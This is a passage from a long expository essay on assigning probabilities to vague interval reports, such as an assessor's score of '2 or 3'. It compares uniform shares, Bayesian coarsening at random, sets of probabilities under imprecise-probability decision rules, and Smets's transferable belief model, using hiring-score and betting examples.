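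The best estimate can also lie away from the middle of the interval. If the handbook gives 16.52 for copper but puts the limits at 16.40 and 16.92, a rectangular distribution doesn't fit, because its average is 16.66. JCGM gave the maximum entropy solution, in which the probability density falls exponentially from the lower bound to the upper, and suggested the rectangular distribution's variance as a simple approximation. An assessor who says "2 to 4, but nearer 2" has likewise ruled out equal shares.

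In a supplement to the Guide, JCGM (2008) derived the rectangular rule from maximum entropy and credited the principle to Jaynes. The supplement assigns other distributions to other kinds of information, such as a normal distribution when a laboratory has only a best estimate and its standard uncertainty. JCGM added that such distributions "encode the knowledge and expertise of the metrologist", who is responsible for the result.

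The rule is still in force. The 2008 text is now part of a suite of documents, which JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) introduces. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the same 2008 text and lists it as confirmed. In July 2026, ISO approved an amendment on nonlinear measurement models, *Uncertainty of measurement* (2026). The committee draft of that amendment, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), changes one passage on calculating estimates and one worked example, but not the rule for bounds.

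### What the interval leaves out

A subjective Bayesian starts from the fact that "2 or 3" is something an assessor wrote. The probability of a score, once you have read the report, depends on how probable the score was beforehand and on how likely the assessor was to write those words if that was the score:

P(score | report) = P(score) × P(report | score) / sum of the same product over all scores.

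Suppose 20% of earlier candidates scored 2 on this criterion and 40% scored 3, and you use those figures as your prior probabilities. The shares then depend on the assessor's habits.

| Chance of writing "2 or 3" for a 2 | Chance of writing it for a 3 | Products | Shares of 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.10 and 0.20 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.05 and 0.40 | 1/9 and 8/9 |

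In the first row, the assessor is equally likely to be vague about either score, so the report rules out the other scores but doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of 2 and 3. In the second, the assessor always reports a 2 vaguely, so the report is evidence for a 2 and happens to cancel the difference in the priors. In the last row, the assessor always reports a 3 vaguely but usually reports a 2 exactly.

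The odds of a 3 against a 2 are therefore the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their chances of leading to the report. Equal shares are correct when that product is 1, either because both scores were equally common and equally likely to lead to the report, or because a difference in how common they were offsets a difference in those chances, as in the second row.

The 1999 complaint about extraneous data therefore applies less to priors that a company takes from its own records, since leaving those data out would waste information. It applies more to the reporting chances, because few companies will have recorded how often a director writes "2 or 3" for a candidate who deserves a 3. Smets counted modelling the missing information among the assumptions that probabilists add, and the first two columns of the table are such a model. He also wrote that if all the data for a probability analysis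 were available, one should use them in the belief function analysis, which would then reduce to the probability model. He and a subjective Bayesian would therefore agree on any row of the table if they knew that it applied.

When nobody knows the reporting chances, a Bayesian still has to choose them. A bettor who is sure only that neither chance is more than twice the other can give score 2 any share of the probability between 1/5 and 1/2. A strict Bayesian averages over that uncertainty to get one number. That number depends partly on a judgement about the assessor, which two reasonable people may make differently.

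### Coarsening at random

In 1991 the statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Donald Rubin stated the condition under which one may ignore the assessor's habits. They called it coarsening at random, coarsening being the step from an exact value to a set that contains it. For a report U, the condition is that

P(report U | score s) is the same for every possible score s in U.

Bayesian conditioning on U then gives the right answer. Being told "2 or 3" is a different event from the score being 2 or 3, but it has the same effect on the probabilities. The scores keep their prior proportions, so they get equal shares only if their priors were equal.

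Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, used the Monty Hall puzzle to show how easily the condition fails. A car is behind one of three doors, each with probability 1/3. You pick door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. If the car was behind door 2, he had to open door 3. If it was behind door 1, he could have opened either of the others, and we assume he chose by tossing a coin. Multiplying each prior by the probability that he opens door 3 gives 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 for door 1 and 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 for door 2. The shares are therefore 1/3 and 2/3, and switching is better. Anyone who splits the probability evenly between doors 1 and 2 because their priors were equal gets the wrong odds, and so does a follower of Smets who records only that the car is behind one of those two doors.

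The longer version of *Updating Probabilities* proves that the condition is certain to hold, whatever the priors, only if the possible reports don't overlap. If the form offers only the boxes "1", "2 or 3" and "4 or 5", every score of 2 or 3 goes in the middle box. With the priors above, the shares are then 1/3 and 2/3.

The condition is harder to satisfy when reports overlap. Suppose candidates score 2, 3 or 4, and the form offers only "2 or 3" and "3 or 4". A 2 always leads to "2 or 3". For that report to satisfy the condition, a 3 must always lead to it as well. But then a 3 never leads to "3 or 4", while a 4 always does, so the second report violates the condition. An assessor who uses both reports therefore can't satisfy the condition for both, unless a 3 is impossible or certain.

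The hiring example of Dubois and colleagues has the same difficulty. Suppose a director could give only the example's four answers for learning capacity: "2 to 3", "2 to 4", "4" and "1 to 5". A candidate who deserves a 1 could receive only "1 to 5", so the condition would require the director to write "1 to 5" for every candidate. A director who may also give any exact mark can satisfy the condition in other ways, for instance by writing "2 or 3" for 30% of the candidates who deserve a 2 and 30% of those who deserve a 3, and giving everyone else an exact mark.

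One can't tell from the vague reports alone whether coarsening at random holds. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that, whatever the frequencies of the reports, some way of producing them satisfies the condition. *Updating Probabilities* adds that this may require some scores to have zero probability, which can make it unbelievable. Even so, an assessor who writes "2 or 3" for a third of all candidates could be any of the three assessors in the table.

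This assumption is standard in medical statistics. When a patient is healthy at one clinic visit and ill at the next, *Boosting methods for interval-censored data with regression and classification* (2026) assumes that, given the patient's characteristics, the two dates carry no information about when the illness began except that it began between them. This is plausible when the clinic fixes the dates in advance, but less so when patients come in because they feel unwell. It is similarly less plausible for a director who chooses the words after meeting the candidate.

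Researchers can also design a survey so that the condition holds. *Interval Privacy* (2021) describes a web survey that asked people whether their answers to sensitive questions were above or below a randomly drawn number, then repeated this with numbers drawn from the range that remained. Two true answers on the same side of every number drawn lead to the same report, so the report is equally likely from either. A company could do the same by asking directors whether a candidate deserves more than a randomly chosen mark.

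Reports that express degrees, such as "2, perhaps 3", are at the other extreme. *Non-ignorable fuzziness in granular counts* (2026) concludes that such reports of gene activity counts typically violate coarsening at random, because the chance of a given report varies with how well the true value fits it. A person is presumably more likely to write "2, perhaps 3" when the true score is 2 than when it is 3.

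### Ranges checked against exact values

A direct test of equal shares needs vague reports together with exact values for the same cases. In one of the experiments that Smets described in 1999, Y. De Smet generated 200 artificial cases in each of three classes, A, B and C, and replaced each label with a pair. Half the A cases became "A or B" and half "A or C", and the other classes were split the same way. Among the cases labelled "A or B", 100 were A and 100 were B, but this even split follows from how De Smet constructed the data. De Smet's rule is the one that coarsening at random requires when all three classes occur and the reports are the three pairs, because each pair must then appear for exactly half the cases in each of its classes.

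Equal shares may not fit a real range. Companies often forecast their earnings as a range, and accounting researchers have used the midpoint, which is also the average under equal shares, as the best proxy for what managers expected. Ciconte, Kirk and Tucker, in *Does the midpoint of range earnings forecasts represent managers' expectations?*, argued that managers lose more by missing a forecast than they gain by beating it, and so should place their true expectation near the top of the range. They found evidence for this in forecasts from 1996 to 2010, and professional analysts barely corrected for it.

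The finding concerns what managers expected, so it doesn't give the share of companies that ended up in each part of the range. It is still good evidence against treating a range as neutral when the person who states it can gain from where it is set. Similarly, a director who will take the blame for a bad hire might set a range slightly too low, and one who wants to fill the post quickly might set it slightly too high.

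Pathologists grade precancerous changes of the cervix from 1 to 3, and some biopsies come back as "CIN2–3". For *Determinants of cervical high-risk human papillomavirus positivity among Rwandan women*, a study of women living with HIV, a team reviewed 1,377 biopsies and assigned every CIN2–3 diagnosis to grade 2, as part of what they called a conservative procedure. This kept the data simple, but if some of those biopsies were grade 3, it made the severe grade look rarer than it was. The team didn't later establish the exact grades, so the study can't show whether an even split between grades 2 and 3 would have been more accurate.

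Without exact values, statisticians have to model how people report. *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators* (2026) models each survey answer as depending on a true value and the respondent's unobserved rounding habit. If people round to the nearest 1, 5 or 10, an answer of 37 must be exact to the unit, while an answer of 50 may stand for anything from 45 to 55. The spread of true values among people who answer 50 depends on how many people round and by how much, which can be only partly inferred from the rounded answers.

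A company could collect the missing data by asking those of its directors who wrote "2 or 3" to interview some of the candidates again and settle on one mark. Counting the 2s and 3s would then estimate the shares directly, without a prior or a theory of why directors are vague. This would work only where a second interview can produce an exact mark. If a director isn't competent to judge the criterion, someone else would have to give the mark.

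## Using every probability the interval allows

A Bayesian with no record of a director's habits still has to settle on one distribution. Isaac Levi and Peter Walley thought that evidence can fail to determine a single distribution, and that a person shouldn't adopt one when it does. On their view, someone who reads "2 or 3" and knows nothing more should keep every distribution that gives the two scores a total probability of 1. If p is the probability of a 3, p can be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected score, 2(1 − p) + 3p = 2 + p, can be anything from 2 to 3.

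Levi called such a collection of distributions a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each hold one distribution. Here the members agree that the score isn't 4 but disagree about whether a 3 is more likely than a 2.

Suppose you can choose between a ticket that pays $1 if the score is 2 and one that pays $1 if it is 3. If you give the two scores equal probabilities, you are indifferent, and raising the first prize to $1.01 makes you prefer that ticket. If you instead use every probability the interval allows, you are undecided, and the extra cent doesn't change that, because some of those probabilities still make a 3 far more likely than a 2. The philosopher Mark Kaplan drew this distinction between indifference and indecision, and argued that poor evidence sometimes obliges a person to be undecided.

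### Choosing with a set

Suppose a post requires an expected score of at least 2.4. Let hiring be worth the score minus 2.4, which is −0.4 for a 2 and 0.6 for a 3, and let rejecting be worth 0. The expected value of hiring is then p − 0.4. With equal shares it is 0.1, so the company hires. With the whole set it ranges from −0.4 to 0.6, so the company needs a further rule to decide. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compared the main candidate rules, including the second, third and last in this table.

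| Rule | Hiring | Rejecting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.1 | 0 | Hire |
| Highest minimum expected value (Γ-maximin) | −0.4 | 0 | Reject |
| Highest maximum expected value (Γ-maximax) | 0.6 | 0 | Hire |
| Smallest maximum expected regret | 0.4 | 0.6 | Hire |
| Best under some distribution (E-admissibility) | if p is at least 0.4 | if p is at most 0.4 | Either |

According to *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), when the set contains every distribution, an option's worst expected value is its worst value in any single state. Γ-maximin, the most cautious rule, therefore treats a score of "2 or 3" as a certain 2. It would reject the candidate even if the post required only 2.01.

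E-admissibility is Levi's rule, although he added further conditions for choosing among the options it keeps. Walley favoured a more permissive rule, maximality, which drops an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, contrasts both rules with Γ-maximin. E-admissibility and maximality can disagree once there are three options. Suppose the company can also offer a trial contract, worth −0.25 if the score is 2 and 0.25 if it is 3. For every p, either hiring or rejecting is better than the trial, so Levi's rule drops it. But the trial is better than hiring when p is below 0.3 and better than rejecting when p is above 0.5. Neither alternative is better than the trial for every p, so maximality keeps it.

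The choice of rule also affects what information is worth. Suppose you must pick one of the two $1 tickets without tossing a coin to decide. Anyone with a single distribution expects at least 50 cents from the better ticket, so they would pay at most 50 cents to learn the score first. Under Γ-maximin either ticket is worth nothing, so learning the score is worth the full dollar. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) reports that the Γ-maximin value of information can exceed its value under every distribution in the set, as it does here.

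Some writers see no fault in a rule that leaves the choice open. In *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, Bradley argued that under severe uncertainty rationality may do no more than rule out some options. The set still decides clear cases. Every rule in the table recommends hiring if the post requires 1.9 and rejecting if it requires 3.1.

### The same bounds as the transferable belief model

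In the examiner example, the distributions in the set differ only in how they divide the half that isn't on score 1. A group of scores has its lowest probability when as much of that half as possible goes outside the group. For {1, 2}, all of it can go to score 3, which leaves 1/2. For {2, 3}, none of it can go outside, so the lowest probability is again 1/2. A group has its highest probability when as much of the half as possible goes inside, which gives 1 for {1, 2} and 1/2 for {2, 3}. These lowest and highest probabilities are the TBM's beliefs and plausibilities. Smith (2022) explains in *Respecting evidence* that the same holds for any belief function. Dividing each mass among the members of its set in every possible way produces a set of distributions, and a group's lowest probability across those distributions is its belief.

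Sets of probabilities can express some evidence that masses can't. Suppose you know only that none of three possible scores has a probability above 1/2. The lowest probability is then 0 for each single score and 1/2 for each pair. A belief function with those values would need a mass of 1/2 on each of the three pairs, for a total of 1.5, but masses must add up to 1.

Smets accepted the arithmetic but denied that it made his theory one of lower probabilities, because he assumed no unknown probability behind a belief. The TBM starts with the belief function, and the set of probabilities is a by-product obtained by collecting the pignistic probabilities for every possible betting frame.

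This objection works against people who use a set to stand for one unknown number. Smets agreed that a set is the right model when somebody has a probability in mind and tells you only its bounds. But Levi and Walley also distinguished that case from the one they cared about, in which there is no correct probability to find. Walley wrote, in a passage Smith quotes, that it is "misleading and unnecessary" to treat a belief function as a lower bound on an unknown probability.

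Smets and Levi still disagreed about whether any two propositions can be compared. Smets assumed that a person can always say which of two propositions they believe more, or that they believe both equally, and he admitted that this assumption excludes sets of probabilities. In the examiner example, a follower of Smets believes in scores 2 and 3 equally, to degree 0, while the committee has no joint view about which is more likely. Smets's theory also revises beliefs by moving masses, while Levi's conditions each distribution.

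### Smith's case for belief functions

Smith agrees with Levi and Walley that a single distribution can't adequately represent poor evidence. In his example, Max knows nothing about a coin and gives heads a probability of 1/2. A laboratory then reports that the coin is balanced. Max now has much better evidence, but his probability is still 1/2. Sets of distributions and belief functions can both represent the change. Smith concedes that sets can represent every distinction that belief functions can, so he has to show that belief functions represent them better.

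He first argues that the belief function is simpler. If you know nothing, it puts a mass of 1 on the frame, whereas the set of probabilities contains infinitely many distributions. This argument is weak, because "every distribution" is as short a description as "all the mass on the frame".

His challenge to the reasoning behind sets is stronger. Defenders of sets argue that because the evidence rules out some distributions without singling one out, a person's belief state consists of all those that remain. Smith replies that this follows only if belief must be made of probability distributions, and he found no convincing argument for that in the literature. When a reliable source says only that a woman committed a crime, the evidence is definite. It supports the claim that a woman did it but not the claim that Anne did, and it would be absurd to tell Anne that you have evidence against her.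 By the same reasoning, "2 or 3" is a definite statement about a pair of scores.

A defender of sets can answer that people need probabilities in order to act. A belief of 0 in score 2 doesn't tell you what to pay for a ticket that wins if the score is 2. Smets used equal shares to get a price. The set of all probabilities the interval allows gives a lowest and a highest price without assuming equal shares.

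Smith also argues that sets of probabilities can't represent one-sided evidence. A detective with ten hidden microphones hears a woman's voice on a recording, but because of a fault there is only a 10% chance that it comes from the crime scene. The belief that a woman did it rises from 0 to 0.1, while the belief that a man did it stays at 0. With a set, raising the lowest probability for a woman to 0.1 also cuts the highest probability for a man from 1 to 0.9. But the plausibility that a man did it also falls from 1 to 0.9, and the lowest probability for a man stays at 0, like the belief. Both approaches give the same numbers, so the dispute is about which number to call the degree of belief. Smith chooses the lower one, while Levi and the philosopher James Joyce held that a set contains more information than its bounds.

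Smith's most troubling example for sets of probabilities is a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, adapted here to scores. An assessor who knows whether a candidate scored 2 or 3 writes the true score on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side, then paints over the coin's own markings so that you can't tell heads from tails. Before the toss, the probability of heads is 1/2. If the coin lands with "3" showing, you know that it landed heads exactly if the score is 3, so the probability of heads now equals p, which may be anything from 0 to 1. The probability would have widened in the same way if "2" had come up, an effect statisticians call dilation.

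Smith puts half the mass on "heads and 3" and half on "tails and 2", so the belief in heads stays at 1/2. The belief in each score also becomes 1/2, because the coin amounts to a report with a 50% chance of being true. Defenders of sets answer that each member of the committee reasons correctly. Someone who is almost sure of a 3 should take a visible "3" as strong evidence of heads, and the visible face is irrelevant to heads only for someone with p = 1/2. This explains the result, but it is still uncomfortable to know before the toss that you will give up a well-founded 1/2 whatever comes up.

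### A set that never learns

A set that contains every distribution learns nothing from evidence that falls short of certainty. Suppose a second assessor, who is right nine times out of ten whichever score is true, says "3". Bayes' rule turns p into

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)),

which multiplies the odds of a 3 by nine. As p runs from 0 to 1, so does the result, and the range is as wide as before. Ten independent reports of this kind multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion, but some distributions in the set began with odds far below one in 3.5 billion. Philosophers call this belief inertia. With the 2.4 threshold, a company that follows E-admissibility would stay undecided after any number of such reports, and one that follows Γ-maximin would go on rejecting.

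White's example was a 90% accurate laboratory test that reports which of two chemicals a tube contains. He thought it obvious that you should be 90% confident in the result even if you knew nothing about the tube beforehand. Smith's model gives that answer and a full set doesn't, which Smith calls a devastating objection to sets. But the answer is less obvious than White thought. If only 1% of the laboratory's tubes contained the reported chemical, the result would make it only about 8% likely, so someone who has no idea how common the chemical is doesn't know how far to trust the result. A Bayesian who started with equal probabilities for the two chemicals would also be 90% confident.

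Walley accepted that complete ignorance stays complete. He called it a "rather trivial state of uncertainty" and recommended sets that come close to it without containing every distribution. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, agrees that the full set is the correct response to complete ignorance, because it includes people who become surer of tails each time a coin lands heads. He therefore considers distributions that do learn. Each has a starting probability γ and a number λ that measures how slowly it responds to evidence. After s successes in n trials, the probability of another success is

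(γλ + s) / (λ + n).

Suppose the company again interviews 20 candidates with the report "2 or 3", and 12 turn out to be 3s. If λ is 2 and γ can be anything between 0 and 1, the probability that the next such candidate is a 3 could at first be anything between 0 and 1. After the 20 interviews it lies between 12/22 and 14/22, or about 0.55 and 0.64, and the whole committee votes to hire at 2.4. If λ is 50, the range is 0.17 to 0.89 and the choice stays open. Bradley points out that even a set made up entirely of distributions that learn never narrows its range if it includes all of them, because λ then has no upper limit.

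So somebody has to choose a limit. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the dilemma this creates for people who think beliefs should reflect only the evidence. Someone who starts with the full set never learns, and the ways of avoiding this seem to go beyond the evidence. Joyce likewise asked what principled reason there could be for preferring one narrower range of starting probabilities to another. A limit on λ avoids that question because it leaves the starting probability open and restricts only how stubborn a person may be. It assumes less than equal shares do, but the assessor didn't supply it either. The 1999 complaint about extraneous data therefore applies, in a weaker form, to any set that allows learning from uncertain reports.

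### Two bets and a certain $5

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argued that there is no acceptable way to act on a set of probabilities. You will be offered two bets, one straight after the other. You know the terms in advance and will learn nothing relevant in between. Applied to the report "2 or 3", they are:

- Bet A: you lose $10 if the score is 3 and win $15 if it is 2.
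- Bet B: you win $15 if the score is 3 and lose $10 if it is 2.

Accepting both bets, A and B, brings you $5 for certain. Elga allowed that a rational person may decline one of them, but not both. Someone with a single distribution never declines both, because A is favourable when p is below 0.6 and B when p is above 0.4. Someone who keeps the full set of distributions may find each bet optional, decline both and forgo the $5.

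Elga considered several repairs. The first is to bet at the midpoint of the range, but it is strange for evidence too poor to fix a probability to fix a price to the cent. The same complaint applies to Smets, whose follower bets on "2 or 3" at exactly 1/2 and so accepts both bets. Smets replies that the price is not a belief. The second repair is to narrow your set to values of p of 0.6 or more once you have declined A, but your own choice is not evidence about the candidate. The third obliges you to accept B once you have declined A. Elga responds with the example of Sally, a bettor who cares only about money. Declining B has the same consequences for her whether or not anyone offered her A first, so it can't be irrational in one case and fine in the other.

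Levi had already accepted that a rational person may decline both bets, since they need not use the same distribution for two separate choices. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) replied that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people who use sets of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices.

In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defended Γ-maximin instead. If you follow this rule and look ahead, you know that after accepting A you would also accept B, since accepting B secures $5 and declining it risks losing $10. If you declined A, you would decline B too and end with nothing. So you accept both. Chandler made a similar point in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and Elga (2012) conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that his argument fails against this rule.

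Elga added that Γ-maximin sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information. In White's painted coin case, someone offers you a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 on heads. If you decide before seeing which score is showing, the ticket is worth 50 cents to you, so you expect to gain 10. If you have to look first, the lowest probability of heads becomes 0 and you decline, so you would pay up to 10 cents not to look.

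E-admissibility has its own drawback, since someone who follows it may miss out on Elga's $5. This is less serious than a Dutch book, because someone who declines both bets ends up with the money they started with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a flaw in the decision rules wouldn't show that the beliefs are wrong. It also says that a parallel argument would rule out goods that nobody can rank against each other, which seems too strong.

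## Whether the answer may depend on how the scores are grouped

A follower of Smets and a Bayesian who assigns equal probabilities both quote an exact price for a bet on a score known only to lie in an interval. Both prices depend on which list of possible answers someone chooses.

Suppose the report is "2, 3 or 4" and a candidate needs at least a 3 to pass. If you give the three scores equal probabilities, a pass has probability 2/3. If you ask only whether the candidate passed, you have two possibilities and no reason to prefer either, so a pass has probability 1/2.

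A Bayesian who settles on one list avoids contradiction by adding up the probabilities of the passing scores instead of applying the principle of indifference a second time. But the first application is hard to justify, because the Bayesian has no more reason to choose between "pass" and "fail" than among 2, 3 and 4.

Keynes's condition that the alternatives can't be split further supports giving equal probabilities to the marks, because "pass" divides into 3 and 4 while a 2 doesn't divide. This is the best defence of equal shares in the hiring case. The assessor chose among whole marks and the company drew its pass line later, so there is more reason to treat the marks equally than to treat "pass" and "fail" equally. But the probability of a pass then depends on how the form was designed. If the form allowed half marks, "2 to 4" would cover five marks, three of them passes, and a pass would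 have probability 3/5 instead of 2/3.

The difference shrinks with more evidence. Suppose the company again interviews 20 candidates with this report and finds that 12 had passed. A Bayesian who began by treating all frequencies of 2s, 3s and 4s as equally likely gives the next such candidate a 14/23 chance of passing, or 0.61. One who did the same with passes and fails gives 13/22, or 0.59. The gap is now about 0.02, down from 0.17 before the interviews.

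### Minutes and speeds

Keynes's condition gives no help with quantities that can be divided for ever. Suppose a candidate took between 2 and 4 minutes over a test task, which is a speed of between 15 and 30 tasks an hour. Did the candidate take at most 3 minutes? If you spread probability evenly over the time, the answer is yes with probability 1/2. But "at most 3 minutes" means "at least 20 an hour", and if you spread probability evenly over the speed, its probability is

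(30 − 20) / (30 − 15) = 2/3.

An even spread over speed gives the time t a density of 4/t², which is four times as high at 2 minutes as at 4. Dezert (2017) argued more generally, in lecture slides, that someone who knows nothing about a quantity W also knows nothing about 1/W, yet an even spread over one is uneven over the other. Dezert took this as a reason to use belief functions.

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known puzzle of this kind in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of the equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if you choose the chord's ends evenly around the circle, 1/2 if you choose its distance from the centre evenly, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint evenly over the area. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up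 to 2 centimetres. The chance that a side is at most 1 centimetre is 1/2 if you spread probability evenly over length, 1/4 if you spread it over the area of a face, and 1/8 if you spread it over volume.

Jaynes defended indifference by applying it to whole problems instead of to lists of outcomes. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or position, so the answer should be the same for a larger circle or one in a slightly different place. Of Bertrand's three methods, only spreading the chords' distances from the centre evenly meets that requirement, so Jaynes concluded that the answer is 1/2. He also reported that tossing straws at a circle on the floor gave results consistent with this.

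The same approach gives one answer whether we use the candidate's time or speed. Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of the time gives "at most 3 minutes" a probability of ln(3/2) / ln(4/2), or about 0.58. Using the logarithm of the speed gives the same number, ln(30/20) / ln(30/15). The approach would also give one answer for van Fraassen's cubes if their sides ran from 1 centimetre to 2. But when the sides can be as small as you like, the logarithm has no lower bound, so probability can't be spread evenly over it.

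The choice of transformations is also a problem. Suppose the task always begins with one minute of reading, which the assessor left out of the timing. The total time is then 3 to 5 minutes, and an even spread over its logarithm gives "at most 4 minutes in total" a probability of 0.56 instead of 0.58, although the evidence hasn't changed. Jaynes's method works when we can tell from the problem which redescriptions should make no difference, but we can't tell that from "2 to 4 minutes".

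The choice of scale has little effect on the average and the standard deviation. An even spread over time gives an average of 3 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.58, while an even spread over speed gives 2.77 and 0.56.

### Masses stay put and prices move

The split into "3 minus" and "3 plus" showed that, in the TBM, regrouping the scores changes betting probabilities but not beliefs. To move masses to a coarser list, you replace each set of scores with the set of groups it overlaps. A set lies wholly inside "pass" exactly when "pass" is the only group it overlaps, so regrouping can't change the belief in a pass or its plausibility.

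Suppose you know that a candidate's score is 2, 3 or 4, and an assessor you trust to degree 0.4 says it is 4. You put 0.4 on {4} and 0.6 on {2, 3, 4}.

| List of possible answers | Belief in a pass | Plausibility of a pass | Pignistic probability of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, fail | 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 minus, 2, 2 plus, 3, 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 |

Only the betting probability moves, because the pignistic formula divides the 0.6 by the number of answers on the list.

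Smets illustrated the contrast with a story about a guard in a power plant. Two alarms, A1 and A2, are on, and the guard has never heard of either. He reads in the instruction book that A1 is on when circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and that A2 is on when circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. He has never heard of the circuits, so he puts all his belief about C on "C1 or C2" and all his belief about D on "D1, D2 or D3". If he has to bet, he gives C1 probability 1/2 and D1 probability 1/3. He then reads that C is in state C1 if and only if D is in state D1. C1 is therefore equivalent to D1, and C2 is equivalent to "D2 or D3".

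The guard's beliefs don't change, because C1 and D1 both had a belief of 0. His betting probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3 don't change either. Smets said they differ because the two betting frames differ. A trained Bayesian would probably have begun with these numbers too, but must now give C1 and D1 the same probability. Smets asked which number the Bayesian, who knows nothing about the circuits, should revise, and why.

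A Bayesian can answer by considering both circuits together. Two states of C and three of D make six combinations. If each has probability 1/6, the news rules out all but C1 with D1, C2 with D2, and C2 with D3, so C1 and D1 both get probability 1/3. But if C had three states and D had five, the same calculation would give C1 and D1 a probability of 1/9, which is lower than the 1/3 and 1/5 they started with. It is hard to see why learning that two states always occur together should make both less likely. This happens because the calculation treats the circuits as independent until the guard turned the page. A Bayesian could start from some other joint distribution, but the guard has nothing to base one on.

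The follower of Smets avoids the question but prices the same fact differently in the two frames, so anyone who could bet with the guard in both frames at once would be certain to win money from him.

### Is the list part of the decision?

Smets defended the two prices by arguing that the decision determines the betting frame. Answers whose stakes must always be equal count as one. If a company only has to decide whether to hire, and values every pass equally, the stakes on the passing scores, 3 and 4, are always equal. The frame is then "pass" and "fail", and a pass has probability 1/2 on the report "2, 3 or 4". If the salary depends on the exact score, the frame is the three scores, and a pass has probability 2/3.

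This determines which list to use, which the principle of indifference alone doesn't do. But on a natural reading it lets irrelevant options change a decision. Suppose hiring is worth 1 if the candidate passes and −1.5 if the candidate fails, and rejecting is worth 0. If the probability of a pass is 1/2, hiring has an expected value of −0.25, so the company rejects. Now add a senior contract, worth −2 for a score of 2, −1 for a 3 and 0 for a 4. It is never better than rejecting, so nobody would choose it. But because its value differs between a 3 and a 4, the stakes on those scores can now differ, and the frame becomes the three scores. The probability of a pass is then 2/3, so hiring is worth about 0.17 and the company hires.

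A Bayesian with fixed probabilities would ignore the senior contract. A follower of Smets could do the same by using one fine list for every decision, but would then have to justify that list, as the Bayesian does.

The choice of betting frame can greatly change the betting probability. According to Smets, the mathematician Nic Wilson showed in 1993 that the pignistic probabilities from all possible betting frames make up the whole set of compatible distributions, meaning those that give every set at least its belief and at most its plausibility. Suppose you know only that the score is 2 or 3. If you divide score 2 into *a* pieces and score 3 into *b* pieces, and allow a separate bet on each piece, score 2 gets a betting probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*). This is 0.1 with one piece for score 2 and nine for score 3, and 0.9 with the numbers reversed. By choosing *a* and *b*, you can get as close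 as you like to any number from 0 to 1.

In the examiner example, the same trick changes only how the 1/2 assigned to {2, 3} is divided. The price of a bet on score 2 can then be anything between 0 and 1/2, while score 1 keeps its 1/2 however finely you divide that score.

Wilson's result also means that choosing a frame can have the same effect on a bet as choosing a prior. Someone who splits one group of scores into three pieces and the other into seven bets exactly like a Bayesian who gave the two groups prior probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Levi and Walley's approach avoids this difficulty because someone who keeps every distribution gives a pass the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1, whether the list shows three scores or only "pass" and "fail".

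### Adding a prior

Zhou and Feng, in *Extend Transferable Belief Models with Probabilistic Priors* (2015), removed the dependence by adding a prior probability distribution to the TBM. The masses still record the evidence, and regrouping still leaves the beliefs alone. For a bet, you multiply each mass by the prior probability of its set, rescale the results to sum to 1, and divide each one among the members of its set in proportion to their priors. If pr is the prior, this comes to

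BetP(x) = pr(x) × pl({x}) / sum of the same product over all answers.

This has the form of Bayes' theorem, with the plausibility of an answer in place of the chance of the evidence given that answer.

In the guard's case they gave the three states of D equal priors. D1 then has a betting probability of 1/3, and so does C1, because one distribution now covers both circuits. They also worked out that priors of 1/3 for C1 and 2/3 for C2 would lead to the same bets.

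Accepting this solution means conceding a good deal to the Bayesian. The guard no longer treats C1 and C2 alike, although he has no more reason to favour C2 than before. If he had started with equal priors on the states of C, he would have bet on C1 and D1 at 1/2. Someone still has to decide which list comes first, and Zhou and Feng's method then carries that choice over to the other lists.

Their prior doesn't always behave like an ordinary prior, either, because it sometimes has to change with the evidence. With the masses of 0.4 on {4} and 0.6 on {2, 3, 4} again, and equal priors on the three scores, the formula gives a pass a betting probability of 8/11. To get 8/11 from the list "pass, fail", you need a prior of 8/13 for a pass. Before the assessor said "4", the right prior for a pass on that list was 2/3, the sum of the priors of 3 and 4.

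Equal priors also change the examiner example, giving each of the three scores a betting probability of 1/3, although a fair coin gave score 1 a probability of 1/2. To keep the 1/2, you would need priors of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which are the probabilities the Bayesian started with.

### What people do with a list

The list of events in a question affects people's probabilities even when nobody asks them to apply a principle. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed that a typical assessor starts with equal probabilities for the listed events and then adjusts them too little. They called the effect partition dependence and ran five studies. Two found it in judgements about separate events and about continuous quantities, two found that it weakened as people knew more about the subject, and the last found it among leading experts in decision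 analysis.

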